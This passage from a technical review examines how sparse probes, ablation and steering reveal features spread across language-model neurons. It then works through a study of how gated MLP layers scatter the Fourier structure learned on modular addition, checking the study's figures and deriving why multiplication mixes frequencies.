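The model's next step is also linear. The matrix that maps neurons back to the residual stream can add a₁ and a₂ to write out t, just as it could copy t from a single neuron. So a feature that looks weak in every neuron may be fully available to later layers.

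### Probes with a limited number of neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k nonzero weights. A k-sparse probe is a per-neuron probe when k = 1 and an ordinary linear probe when k equals the width of the layer. If the score rises with k, the extra neurons add information about the feature.

Choosing which neurons to probe together is difficult because a layer of 2,048 neurons has about two million possible pairs and far more sets of three or more. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by the difference between their mean activations on positive and negative examples and keep the top k. Gurnee and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives, including a search designed to find the provably best set.

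The study used seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. These models use GELU without a gate, so the results may not carry over to SwiGLU or GEGLU layers. The probes covered more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections, including the language of parliamentary proceedings, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation.

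The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). A perfect probe scores 1. The table shows averages over models and features, using the best layer for each.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
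| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Weights of a larger probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

On average, the best single neuron accounts for most of the probe's performance, and adding seven more raises the score by 0.06 to 0.09. But eight random neurons reach 0.755, although they may have come from a preselected pool. Information about these features is evidently spread across a large number of neurons, so a fairly good score is weak evidence that a neuron is dedicated to a feature.

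The search for the best set of neurons did slightly worse at k = 8 than a simpler method. It considered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in means, and it often reached its one-minute time limit. Filtering neurons one at a time can also discard useful ones. If a₁ = t + r and a₂ = r, where r is uncorrelated with t, a ranking of single neurons puts a₂ at the bottom, even though a₁ − a₂ is exactly t. Sparse probing can therefore miss some of the joint signals it is meant to find.

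Features also vary widely around these averages. On one dataset of true and false factual statements, sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy rose with k until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even this large probe was detecting unexpected completions rather than falsehood.

### French and "social security"

Some of the clearest single neurons responded to the context of a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues first averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed for its language. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also recorded activations token by token. One neuron was active on French tokens and almost nowhere else. They found similar neurons for programming languages, including one that responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other languages.

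Setting one such neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%, and ablating context neurons barely affected other contexts. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, which seems reasonable for a French detector but shows how hard it is to define exactly what the neuron detects. Gurnee and colleagues could not rule out that it also responds to something very rare.

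Compound words gave a different result. The phrase "social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is not obvious from either one alone. For each of 21 such phrases, the probing dataset had 2,000 passages that ended with the phrase and 8,000 whose last two words matched it in only the first or second word. Many individual neurons in early layers separated the two groups almost perfectly.

On a wider sample of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The high probe scores were correct for the dataset, but the dataset contained few of the phrases that would have shown that the neurons were polysemantic. A per-neuron probe can therefore overstate a neuron's alignment with a feature as well as understate it.

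For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that each responded to the phrase and to many other things. Few other phrases activated all three strongly, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. This is superposition of the kind the toy models predicted. Superposition suits two-word phrases particularly well because only one can end at a given token, so two of these features are never active at once.

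Even so, the neuron axes mattered. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in four early layers of a one-billion-parameter model, the 50 best neurons for a compound word were more predictive than the 50 best coordinates after a random linear change of basis. The model uses several neurons for each compound word, but far fewer than it would if the word's direction were random.

### Other reasons for a score to rise with k

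A feature that takes several neurons to detect isn't necessarily in superposition. "Living female soccer player" might combine three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. All three could be monosemantic, but a probe for the combination would do badly at k = 1 and well at k = 3. A probe for "athlete" could behave similarly if the model has a separate neuron for each sport. Usually only one of those neurons would be active at a time, since most athletes play only one sport, and a researcher can check for this by looking at which neurons are active together.

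Larger models may divide features more finely. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all such text, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A k = 1 probe for "all capitals" then scores worse on the large model, although that model's neurons may be more specific.

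Redundancy also makes the score rise as neurons are added to the probe. If each neuron carries t plus its own independent noise of equal variance, one neuron explains 1/2 of the variance of t, two explain 2/3 and ten explain 10/11, so the curve rises quickly and then flattens. In the rotation example with ten neurons, m of them explain m/10, so the curve is a straight line. The shape of the curve can help distinguish copies of a feature from pieces of it, but real layers probably contain mixtures of both.

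### Sparse probing of gated models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied sparse probes to eight gated models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), on subjects such as sentiment, factual recall, code and toxicity. Because a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, the paper treated each neuron as two possible features, one for each sign.

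Shabalin and Piotrowski scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Depending on the model, the average AUC was between 0.837 and 0.883 with a single signed neuron, and between 0.886 and 0.925 with 16. These figures are slightly inflated because they chose the best layer for each task using the test data.

So single gated neurons can predict many broad features well, and adding neurons helps moderately. This doesn't show whether gating makes features more or less basis-aligned, because the comparison included no ungated models and the Pythia results used different tasks and a different score. The ranking by difference in means also depends on each gated neuron's arbitrary scale, so rescaling a neuron can move it up the ranking without changing what the model computes.

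Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons with features from transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In every model, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature on most of the 113 tasks.

Two-word phrases were an exception. For 1,500 of them, probes in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89 with one neuron and 0.98 to 0.99 with eight. Single transcoder features scored 0.96 to 0.99. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked up the text that most strongly activated the best single neuron for each phrase. That text contained the phrase in 0.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 0.6% and 21.7%.

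This closely resembles the result for compound words in Pythia, so early gated layers seem to spread phrases over polysemantic neurons too. The check with the strongest example is strict, since a neuron can respond reliably to "social security" and still respond more strongly to something else. But it shows again that a neuron can do well on a probing task without being a detector for what the label describes. The same was true of transcoder features. Two Qwen transcoders had the same AUC, but the strongest example contained the phrase for 21.7% of the features in one and only 2.6% in the other.

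### Information that the model does not use

A probe on a whole layer can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it can read out anything that is linearly available, whether or not the model uses it. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), for example, used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events, and found single neurons highly sensitive to both. The paper states only as a conjecture that models use this information in a causal model of the world.

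Part of a probe's accuracy may not depend on training. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran a standard set of sparse probing tasks on the neurons of two gated models. Average accuracy in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B was 0.827, compared with 0.798 for a transformer with random weights. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 0.876 and 0.837. The random networks presumably score this well because different words still produce different activations in them, and the words alone often reveal the label. A probe score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline like the random-weights one before it can count as evidence of something the model learned.

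The same problem arose earlier in work on ranking neurons. These studies used "neuron" for any coordinate of a network's internal vectors, so "unit" is a better word here. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues studied translation and language models built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that preceded transformers. They trained a linear classifier to predict linguistic labels from the units, then ranked the units by the size of their weights in the classifier.

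A classifier trained on all the units of a translation model predicted English parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. When Dalvi and colleagues set all but the top-ranked 10% of units to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8%, and when they kept only the bottom 10%, it fell to 15.8%. The gap was much smaller when they retrained the classifier on each group. The top 10% then reached 89.1% and the bottom 10% reached 80.6%, so even the units ranked least relevant had most of the information. The task was also easy, since always choosing each word's most common label gave 91.6%.

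Dalvi and colleagues then removed units from the translation model itself. They compared the linguistic rankings with one that favoured units that closely matched a unit in a separately trained model. Removing the top 50 units in this second ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing units in the order of the linguistic rankings did less damage than following the second ranking, so the units that best predicted a label were not the ones that translation most depended on.

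Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made two criticisms of such rankings. The first is that researchers often judge a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, which mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They tested three rankings with two kinds of probe on the 768 units of each word's vector in multilingual transformers, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, one probe with random or reversed rankings could beat the other probe with its own best ranking. One of the probes was also better at memorising arbitrary labels for words, which raised its accuracy without improving its ranking.

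Gurnee and colleagues presented their search for the best set as an answer to this criticism, since a provably best set doesn't depend on a ranking. The answer is only partial because of the initial filter and the time limit. It also doesn't address the second criticism, that information can be present without being used.

To test whether the model uses particular units, Antverg and Belinkov changed them and looked at the words that the model predicted. They learned little from setting units to zero, because they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 units in one of the early layers without changing the output. They had more success with steering, which pushes activations towards the average for a different label, such as from masculine to feminine. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of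 "makes". For Spanish gender, steering 50 units in an early layer succeeded for 37% of words. Zeroing the same 50 units never succeeded and caused errors for only 1% of words.

The ranking that worked best for probes with few units was generally poor for steering. For English tense in the same layer, it needed 150 units to reach a success rate of 26%, while a simple ranking by differences in means reached 38% with 30 units. This is good evidence that the information a probe can decode differs from the information the model uses.

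Neither ablation nor steering is conclusive by itself. When ablation has no effect, other units may hold copies of the information, or zero may be close to the unit's usual value. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted people's gender and occupation, but ablating them one at a time barely affected how well the model answered questions about those facts. They couldn't tell whether the model had computed the facts earlier or had backups. Steering can produce an effect that the unit doesn't have on ordinary text. Antverg and Belinkov moved the top-ranked unit by eight times the difference between the two averages, which may push the model into states that it never reaches on such text.

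Ablating single neurons also understates a signal spread across several neurons, by the same factor as a per-neuron probe. If k neurons share t evenly and later layers recover t by adding their activations, setting one neuron to zero changes the result by an amount whose variance is only 1/k that of t. Removing t without changing the other quantities requires changing all k neurons together, along the direction that carries t. Causal tests are therefore most informative on sets of neurons, such as the circuits that Arora and colleagues trace in Llama 3.1.

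## Modular addition learned with and without a gate

Probing a language model is hard partly because nobody knows in advance what its layers compute. Researchers have worked out in detail how a small transformer computes (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. Smithline and Mascioli used this task to compare gated and ungated layers, building on an earlier analysis of an ungated one.

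### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its residual stream had 128 dimensions, and its MLP had 512 ReLU neurons and no gate. The model read a, b and an equals sign, then predicted the answer. Of the 12,769 possible pairs, 30% went into the training set. The model soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

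The model had learned to treat numbers as angles. Picture the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. Adding b turns the point for a through an angle proportional to b, and passing 112 leads back to 0, as the task requires. The network can also use larger steps. At frequency k, the angle between neighbouring numbers is w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. For each frequency it uses, the network does three things:

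1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four other runs with different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

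The second step needs products of waves. Attention can supply some of them, because it multiplies attention weights by the content it moves. An ungated MLP has to produce them with its activation function. A squaring function would make this easy, since (cos(wa) + cos(wb))² contains the term 2cos(wa)cos(wb). ReLU sets the negative part of its input to zero, and a weighted sum of many waves clipped this way can approximate the product. A gated layer multiplies directly, so one might expect its neurons to be especially easy to interpret on this task.

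### One frequency per neuron

Nanda and colleagues took each neuron's activation over all input pairs and fitted it with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the fit at the best frequency explained over 85% of the variance. The neurons' outgoing weights matched these frequencies. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affected the output almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with their polynomials raised loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. They concluded that the computation was "mostly aligned with the neuron basis".

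The output weights use quantities such as cos(w(a+b)), each of which is a weighted sum over a cluster of neurons, so the match between neurons and features is looser than one feature per neuron. The neurons also contain terms that the answer doesn't need. Loss fell by 77% when Nanda and colleagues restricted each neuron to its cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) components at the key frequencies.

The output depends on only ten directions in the 512-dimensional hidden space, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. Keeping just those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. None of the ten is a neuron axis, but the frequencies are divided along the neuron axes, because most neurons are used for only one frequency.

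Later studies of small networks found similar specialisation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), every neuron settled on a single frequency in a generalised version of the task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses part of the process mathematically. While the weights are small, neurons train almost independently, and each neuron's input and output waves shift until the output phase is twice the input phase. The task requires this phase because the product of cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ) contains a wave in a + b with phase 2φ.

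The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its design. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer MLPs use every available frequency, which would be 56 for this task, whereas one-layer transformers use far fewer.

Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a network's only ReLU neuron need not settle on one frequency when it is trained on the full addition table without weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero). This setting is very different from 512 neurons trained with strong weight decay, and Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation. Still, whether a neuron settles on one frequency depends on more than the task and the activation function.

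### The gated version

Smithline and Mascioli kept most of this setup: one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, the same 30% of the data for training, strong weight decay and 40,000 passes through the data. They used GELU in both kinds of layer for the main comparison. The ungated layer had 512 neurons and the gated one 340, so their parameter counts matched to within 1%. Only the ungated layer had biases. They trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds.

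The paper is mainly about mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to one of several smaller MLPs. In its experiments, these layers shifted some of the computation from the MLP into attention. Smithline and Mascioli present the effect of gating as a "secondary finding".

They score each neuron by its Fourier concentration, the share of power at the strongest frequency. They compute this from 113 numbers, one for each possible sum s from 0 to 112. Each number is the neuron's average activation over the pairs with a + b ≡ s (mod 113). Averaging removes anything that doesn't depend on the sum, such as a cos(wa) term, which averages to zero for every s. So the score can't be compared directly with Nanda and colleagues' percentages, which cover the full grid of pairs.

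No average in the study exceeds 0.5, which is probably the maximum because a full Fourier transform splits a pure wave's power equally between frequencies k and 113 − k. On this scale, a neuron with its power spread evenly over three frequencies would score about 0.17, and random noise would score about 0.04.

| Modular addition, five seeds | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 512 | 340 |
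| MLP parameters | 131,712 | 130,560 |
| Fourier concentration, average neuron | 0.34 ± 0.13 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| Fourier concentration, top principal component | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Fourier concentration, average of top six components | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Variance in top ten components | 85.8% | 100.0% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the hidden space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Smithline and Mascioli projected the activations onto each component and scored the resulting signal the same way they scored a neuron.

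On average, gated neurons had half the concentration of ungated ones. But the gated networks had also learned waves, because the layer's main directions of variation were close to pure waves, and ten of them accounted for all of its variance to within rounding. Smithline and Mascioli describe the gate as rotating this structure out of the neuron basis, and conclude that tests of single neurons understate what the layer has learned.

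A mixture of cos(ws) and sin(ws) is still a wave of the same frequency, so rotating a layer's activations within the plane of one frequency would leave every neuron's score unchanged. A neuron's score falls only when it mixes different frequencies. The gated layer's low average score therefore suggests that its neurons carry several frequencies at once, which is worse for a per-neuron probe than a change of phase would be.

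The ungated layer's lower score for its principal components, 0.41 against 0.49, also does not mean that it had less structure. Principal component analysis can mix two frequencies that account for similar amounts of variance, even when every neuron is pure.

### Before and after the multiplication

Smithline and Mascioli scored the two branches of one gated network separately to find where the concentration drops. The gate branch averaged 0.360 and the up branch 0.371. Their product, which is the neuron's activation, averaged 0.220. The ungated network with the same seed averaged 0.443.

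This is the most direct evidence that the multiplication is responsible, because all three scores come from the same neurons in the same trained network. It also fits the algebra, since a product of two waves generally contains frequencies that neither factor had. However, the branches also scored below the ungated network, so part of the difference existed before the multiplication. The breakdown covers only one seed, whose score of 0.220 was above the gated average.

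Linear probes scored 100% on the gate branch, the up branch and the product. Smithline and Mascioli correctly conclude that the information survives the multiplication, but a linear probe's score doesn't depend on which axes carry that information. A perfect score also doesn't show what the MLP contributed. The up branch is a linear map of the residual stream, so anything a linear probe can read there was already linearly readable before the MLP, presumably because attention had computed some of the products.

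Smithline and Mascioli also used the weights alone to combine the gated layer's three matrices into one table of pairwise interactions, then scored its ten strongest components. These averaged 0.38 ± 0.03, well above the score for individual neurons. The method leaves out the gate's activation function, so it describes only an approximation to the layer. The ten components were also selected for strength, while the neuron score is an average over every neuron. It would be fairer to compare them with the ten neurons that matter most to the output.

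### Width and activation function

The gated layer had a third fewer neurons, so some neurons might have had to represent more than one frequency. That seems unlikely on this task, because Nanda and colleagues' network needed only ten directions, far fewer than the gated layer's 340 neurons.

Smithline and Mascioli tested the effect of width on a different task, adding 7 to a three-digit number one digit at a time. Halving an ungated layer from 256 to 128 neurons changed its average concentration only from 0.44 to 0.45. A gated layer with 128 neurons averaged 0.07 ± 0.04. It had more parameters than the 128-neuron ungated layer (24,576 versus 16,640), so neither width nor parameter count seems to explain the drop.

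But the value of 0.07 is hard to reconcile with the definition of the score. For this task, Smithline and Mascioli treated digits as positions on a cycle of ten. A signal of ten numbers has only nine nonzero frequencies, so the largest of the nine shares must be at least one ninth, or 0.11. The average could be 0.07 only if the calculation differed from the description, for example if it counted the signal's constant part in the total or entered silent neurons as zeros. The control still suggests a large difference between gated and ungated layers, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

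The activation function made little difference. With SiLU in place of GELU, which turns the layer into a SwiGLU, the average gated neuron again scored 0.17 and the top principal component scored 0.48. One of the five SiLU networks failed to generalise and ended at 31.5% accuracy, while the other four reached about 99.6%.

### How solid is the gap?

The five ungated networks averaged 0.34 ± 0.13 and the five gated networks averaged 0.17 ± 0.12. These ranges overlap, and a t-test on the summary figures falls just short of significance at the usual 5% threshold. Most of the ungated spread comes from one network, whose neurons averaged 0.09, while the other four networks averaged about 0.40.

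In the paper's detailed results, only three of the five ungated networks reached 99% test accuracy within 40,000 passes, as did 12 of 20 in a larger set of runs, although one of the paper's captions gives about 100% for all variants. Mean accuracy was 66.8% for the ungated networks and 99.4% for the gated ones. The paper is therefore comparing gated networks that had finished learning with ungated networks, some of which had not.

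This probably doesn't explain the gap, and may even hide part of it. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights of their network concentrated on fewer frequencies as it generalised, so unfinished networks should tend to score lower. If the network at 0.09 was one of the two failures, there is a good case for leaving it out, which raises the ungated average to 0.40. If it wasn't, it is a real exception, because it solved modular addition without clean neurons. In either case, at least one of the failures was among the four networks averaging 0.40. This is less surprising because Nanda and colleagues also found that the Fourier circuit forms well before accuracy on held-out pairs rises.

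The same contrast is much clearer in the mixture-of-experts layers, where the average neuron scored 0.48 ± 0.01 without a gate and 0.16 ± 0.10 with one. All the ungated mixture-of-experts networks learned the task. This is better evidence that gating has an effect than the main comparison, because it has neither the overlap nor the failed runs.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper gives two different average concentrations for gated neurons on modular addition, 0.17 in the tables and 0.07 in the figure that compares activations with weights. The figure may use an earlier set of narrower gated networks, which appear elsewhere in the paper, but the caption doesn't identify them. At 0.17, gated neurons have about half the concentration of ungated ones, while at 0.07 they are not far above noise. The table value is safer to use because it is better documented, with seeds,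 widths and parameter counts.

Another problem is that the average gives every neuron equal weight, however weak its activation. The gated layer's top three principal components held 96.5% of its variance, which could happen in two quite different ways. All 340 neurons could respond strongly, each mixing the same few waves. Or a handful of neurons could account for nearly all the variance, perhaps with one clean frequency each, while hundreds of barely active neurons pull down the average. Only the first case would be a serious obstacle to studying neurons one at a time.

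Strong weight decay makes the second possibility plausible, because it shrinks weights that aren't needed for the task. The overall size of the gated layer's weights fell to about a fifth of its earlier value during training. But in the network that Smithline and Mascioli analyzed, the branches scored well above the product, even though their averages include the same quiet neurons. Silent neurons therefore can't easily explain the whole drop, at least in that seed. Weighting each neuron by its variance, or by its effect on the output, would help distinguish the two explanations.

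### Counting tokens

Histogram counting, another task in the same paper, seems to give the opposite result. The network reads ten tokens drawn from an alphabet of 32 and reports how often each one occurs. Using a strict threshold, Smithline and Mascioli found that the share of neurons responding selectively to particular tokens was 0.93 ± 0.02 in gated layers and 0.33 ± 0.03 in ungated ones. Taken at face value, these results mean that gating made neurons far more specific.

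Smithline and Mascioli measured something different, however. They passed token embeddings through the layer's "first projection", which in a gated layer is one of the two branches before the multiplication. Their result is therefore compatible with the one from modular addition, where the branches had more structure than their product. Their inputs were also bare embeddings, whereas an MLP normally receives vectors to which attention has already added information from other tokens.

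The two kinds of network also solved the task differently. A linear classifier could read the count from the residual stream with 75.5% accuracy before the ungated MLP, but with only 28.2% accuracy before the gated one. Attention did much of the counting in the ungated networks, while the MLP did most of it in the gated ones. Token-selective neurons are more useful in an MLP that tracks individual tokens, so the difference in selectivity may reflect where the counting happens more than any effect of the gate on the neuron axes.

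The histogram result suggests a limit on the rotation claim. If a gate is close to zero for every token but one, the product is also close to zero for those other tokens, so the neuron stays selective. A gate that works as a switch can therefore preserve single-neuron structure that a gate carrying a wave would break up. Many features in language models are either present or absent, such as a particular word or language, and gating may preserve these better than the waves of modular addition.

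A gated layer in a large model can have neurons specialised by frequency, and these can be the neurons that matter most for the task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* finds that the 28 neurons that contribute most to addition in one gated layer of Llama fall into groups by period, and that each group responds to and writes Fourier features of the same period. These neurons were selected from thousands, so they don't contradict a low average specialisation across a whole layer.

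## Why multiplication spreads a signal over several neurons

Smithline and Mascioli measured the drop in single-neuron scores but did not derive it. Trigonometry can supply part of the derivation. The calculations in the next three subsections come from the formula for a gated layer, not from their paper, and describe idealised neurons that a trained network may not contain. They show that multiplication can put several waves into one neuron in two ways, only one of which would lower the paper's score.

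### The sum comes with the difference

Adding on a circle takes a difference of two products, with w = 2πk/113 as before:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Leave out the gate's activation function for now. One neuron reads cos(wa) in its gate branch and cos(wb) in its up branch, and a second neuron does the same with the sines. Their activations are

h₁ = cos(wa)·cos(wb) = ½cos(w(a−b)) + ½cos(w(a+b))

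h₂ = sin(wa)·sin(wb) = ½cos(w(a−b)) − ½cos(w(a+b))

Each neuron is an equal mix of a wave in a+b and a wave in a−b, and the task needs only the a+b wave. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ gives cos(w(a+b)), and adding them gives cos(w(a−b)). Over all 12,769 input pairs the two waves are uncorrelated and equally strong, so the direction that carries the answer lies at 45 degrees to both neuron axes. Each neuron therefore explains half the variance of cos(w(a+b)), as in the two-neuron probing example.

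If its branches read only waves of frequency k in a and in b, no single multiplying neuron can produce cos(w(a+b)) alone, whatever weights it learns in training. If a appears in both branches, the product contains a wave in a at twice the frequency, and the same goes for b. The product avoids both of these doubled-frequency waves only if one branch reads only a and the other only b, but then it contains waves in a+b and a−b that are equally strong.

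The activation function on the gate can double the number of neurons again. GELU(z) − GELU(−z) equals z for every z, and the same holds for SiLU. If a neuron has gate input g and up input u, a partner with both input rows negated supplies what the first one lacks:

GELU(g)·u + GELU(−g)·(−u) = g·u

A GEGLU or SwiGLU layer can therefore multiply exactly, but this method takes two neurons for each product. Each neuron holds half the product plus a remainder, and the remainders cancel when the layer adds the two together. The paper doesn't examine whether trained networks use such pairs.

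### Two frequencies in one product

Attention comes before the MLP and can multiply too, so the branches may already contain waves in the sum s = a+b. Suppose the gate branch carries cos(ws) and the up branch carries cos(vs), where v = 2πl/113 for some other frequency l. Then

cos(ws)·cos(vs) = ½cos((w+v)s) + ½cos((w−v)s)

The product has no component at k or l, and its power is split equally between k+l and k−l. A neuron that multiplies two pure waves stays pure only if both branches have the same frequency, in which case the product is ½ + ½cos(2ws), a constant plus a single wave at 2k.

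An ungated ReLU neuron preserves more of its input than a plain product does, because its output has a linear part and the product's does not. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the z/2 term keeps the input's frequency. If the input is cos(ws), about 84% of the output's power, excluding the constant, stays at the input frequency k.

### What the concentration score detects

Smithline and Mascioli's score averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, which removes the wave in a−b. With the sum fixed at s, a−b equals 2a−s. Because 113 is odd, 2a takes every remainder modulo 113 exactly once as a runs through them all, so the wave averages to zero. This leaves ½cos(ws) for h₁ and −½cos(ws) for h₂. Both neurons get the highest possible score, although the sum accounts for only half the variance of each. The low scores of gated neurons must therefore have another cause.

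Nanda and colleagues' test wouldn't catch this kind of mixing either, because cos(wa)·cos(wb) is already a degree-2 polynomial in waves of one frequency. A probe that correlated single neurons with cos(w(a+b)) would catch it. The same neuron can therefore get perfect scores on two reasonable per-neuron tests and a mediocre score on a third.

Mixing different frequencies lowers the concentration score only if the branches already carry waves in a+b. When a neuron multiplies a function of a by a function of b, the averaged signal keeps only the frequencies they share. For example, cos(wa)·cos(vb) averages to zero for every s when w and v differ. The two branches that Smithline and Mascioli scored separately probably carried waves in a+b, because their scores were well above noise and a wave in a plus a wave in b would average to zero. Because the score is a share, however, a faint wave in a+b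 counts as much as a strong one.

The maximum score is 0.5 only if the calculation counts frequencies k and 113−k separately. If it merges them, a pure cosine scores 1. The paper refers only to power at the "dominant FFT frequency", which fits either convention. Even a formula may not show which convention was used. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a very similar ratio for a neuron's weights and reports values of almost exactly 1, which real-valued weights can reach only if each pair of frequencies counts once.

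The maximum score is probably 0.5, since it would be an odd coincidence for the highest averages, 0.48 and 0.49, to fall just below a half if the scale went up to 1. Smithline and Mascioli have released their code, and their trained networks are on Hugging Face, so anyone can check this by recomputing the scores. If the maximum is 0.5, the gated layer's top component is nearly a pure wave, the average gated neuron has about a third of its power at its best frequency, and the average ungated neuron has about two thirds. The ratio between gated and ungated neurons is the same whether the maximum is 0.5 or 1.

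The constant part of the signal could also cause confusion. The paper explicitly drops it when scoring weights but doesn't mention it when scoring neurons. For instance, squaring a wave can leave an averaged signal of 1 + cos(ws), which scores 0.5 without the constant. If the constant counts towards the total power but can't itself be the peak, the score is only 1/6, or 0.17, which is also the reported average for gated neurons. This match is probably a coincidence. GELU outputs are mostly positive and so have large constants, and the ungated neurons in mixture-of-experts layers could hardly have averaged 0.48 if those constants had counted.

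If we assume a ceiling of 0.5 and no constant, we can work out what idealised neurons would score. We use ReLU instead of GELU because its frequencies are easier to calculate.

| Idealised neuron | Strongest frequency | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|
| Gate cos(wa), up cos(wb), no activation function | k | 0.50 |
| Gate and up both cos(ws), no activation function | 2k | 0.50 |
| Gate and up both cos(ws), ReLU on the gate | k | 0.36 |
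| Gate cos(ws), up cos(vs), no activation function | k+l and k−l, tied | 0.25 |
| Gate cos(ws), up cos(vs), ReLU on the gate | l | 0.20 |
| Ungated ReLU neuron with input cos(ws) | k | 0.42 |

The measured averages, 0.220 for the product of the two branches and 0.443 for the ungated network with the same seed, are close to the values for branches with different frequencies and for an ungated ReLU neuron. But another explanation fits about as well. If both branches carry the same signal, with 72% of its power at k and 28% at l, each branch scores 0.36, about what Smithline and Mascioli measured. Multiplying them produces waves at 2k, 2l, k+l and k−l, which lowers the score to 0.18 even though the branches are identical. Average scores can't separate the two explanations, but comparing the main frequency of each neuron's gate branch with that of its up branch would.

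### Why "rotates" is the wrong word

Elementwise multiplication is not a rotation, although Smithline and Mascioli write that gating "rotates" Fourier structure out of the neuron basis. A rotation preserves lengths and is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output. Doubling both branches of a gated layer makes their product four times as large. The product also contains waves at frequencies that neither branch had, which a rotation could not create because it only recombines waves that are already present.

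The gated and ungated layers also differ by more than a rotation. Ten principal components held practically all the variance in the gated layers but not in the ungated ones. A rotation could not produce this difference, because it changes the directions of the principal components but not how much variance each one holds.

The word is defensible in a narrower sense, since switching from the neuron axes to the principal components is a rotation (perhaps with a reflection). In the experiment, some linear combinations of gated neurons were cleaner waves than the neurons themselves. In an appendix, the paper says that the gate "scrambles each neuron's response", which is closer to what multiplication does.

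Describing the effect of gating as a rotation suggests a remedy. If gating only rotated a clean basis, a researcher could look for the opposite rotation, apply it to the layer, and study the resulting units one at a time. Principal components come close to doing this in modular addition because the layer's activity fits into about ten dimensions and consists of a few uncorrelated waves. Principal components separate such waves whenever they differ enough in strength, regardless of what the individual neurons look like or why. This method is not guaranteed to work in a language model layer that stores more features than it has neurons, because there are too few perpendicular axes to give each feature its own.

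### Squaring neurons that keep one frequency

A bilinear neuron squares its input when its gate row and up row are identical. On modular addition, networks of squaring neurons therefore show that multiplication does not force frequencies to mix.

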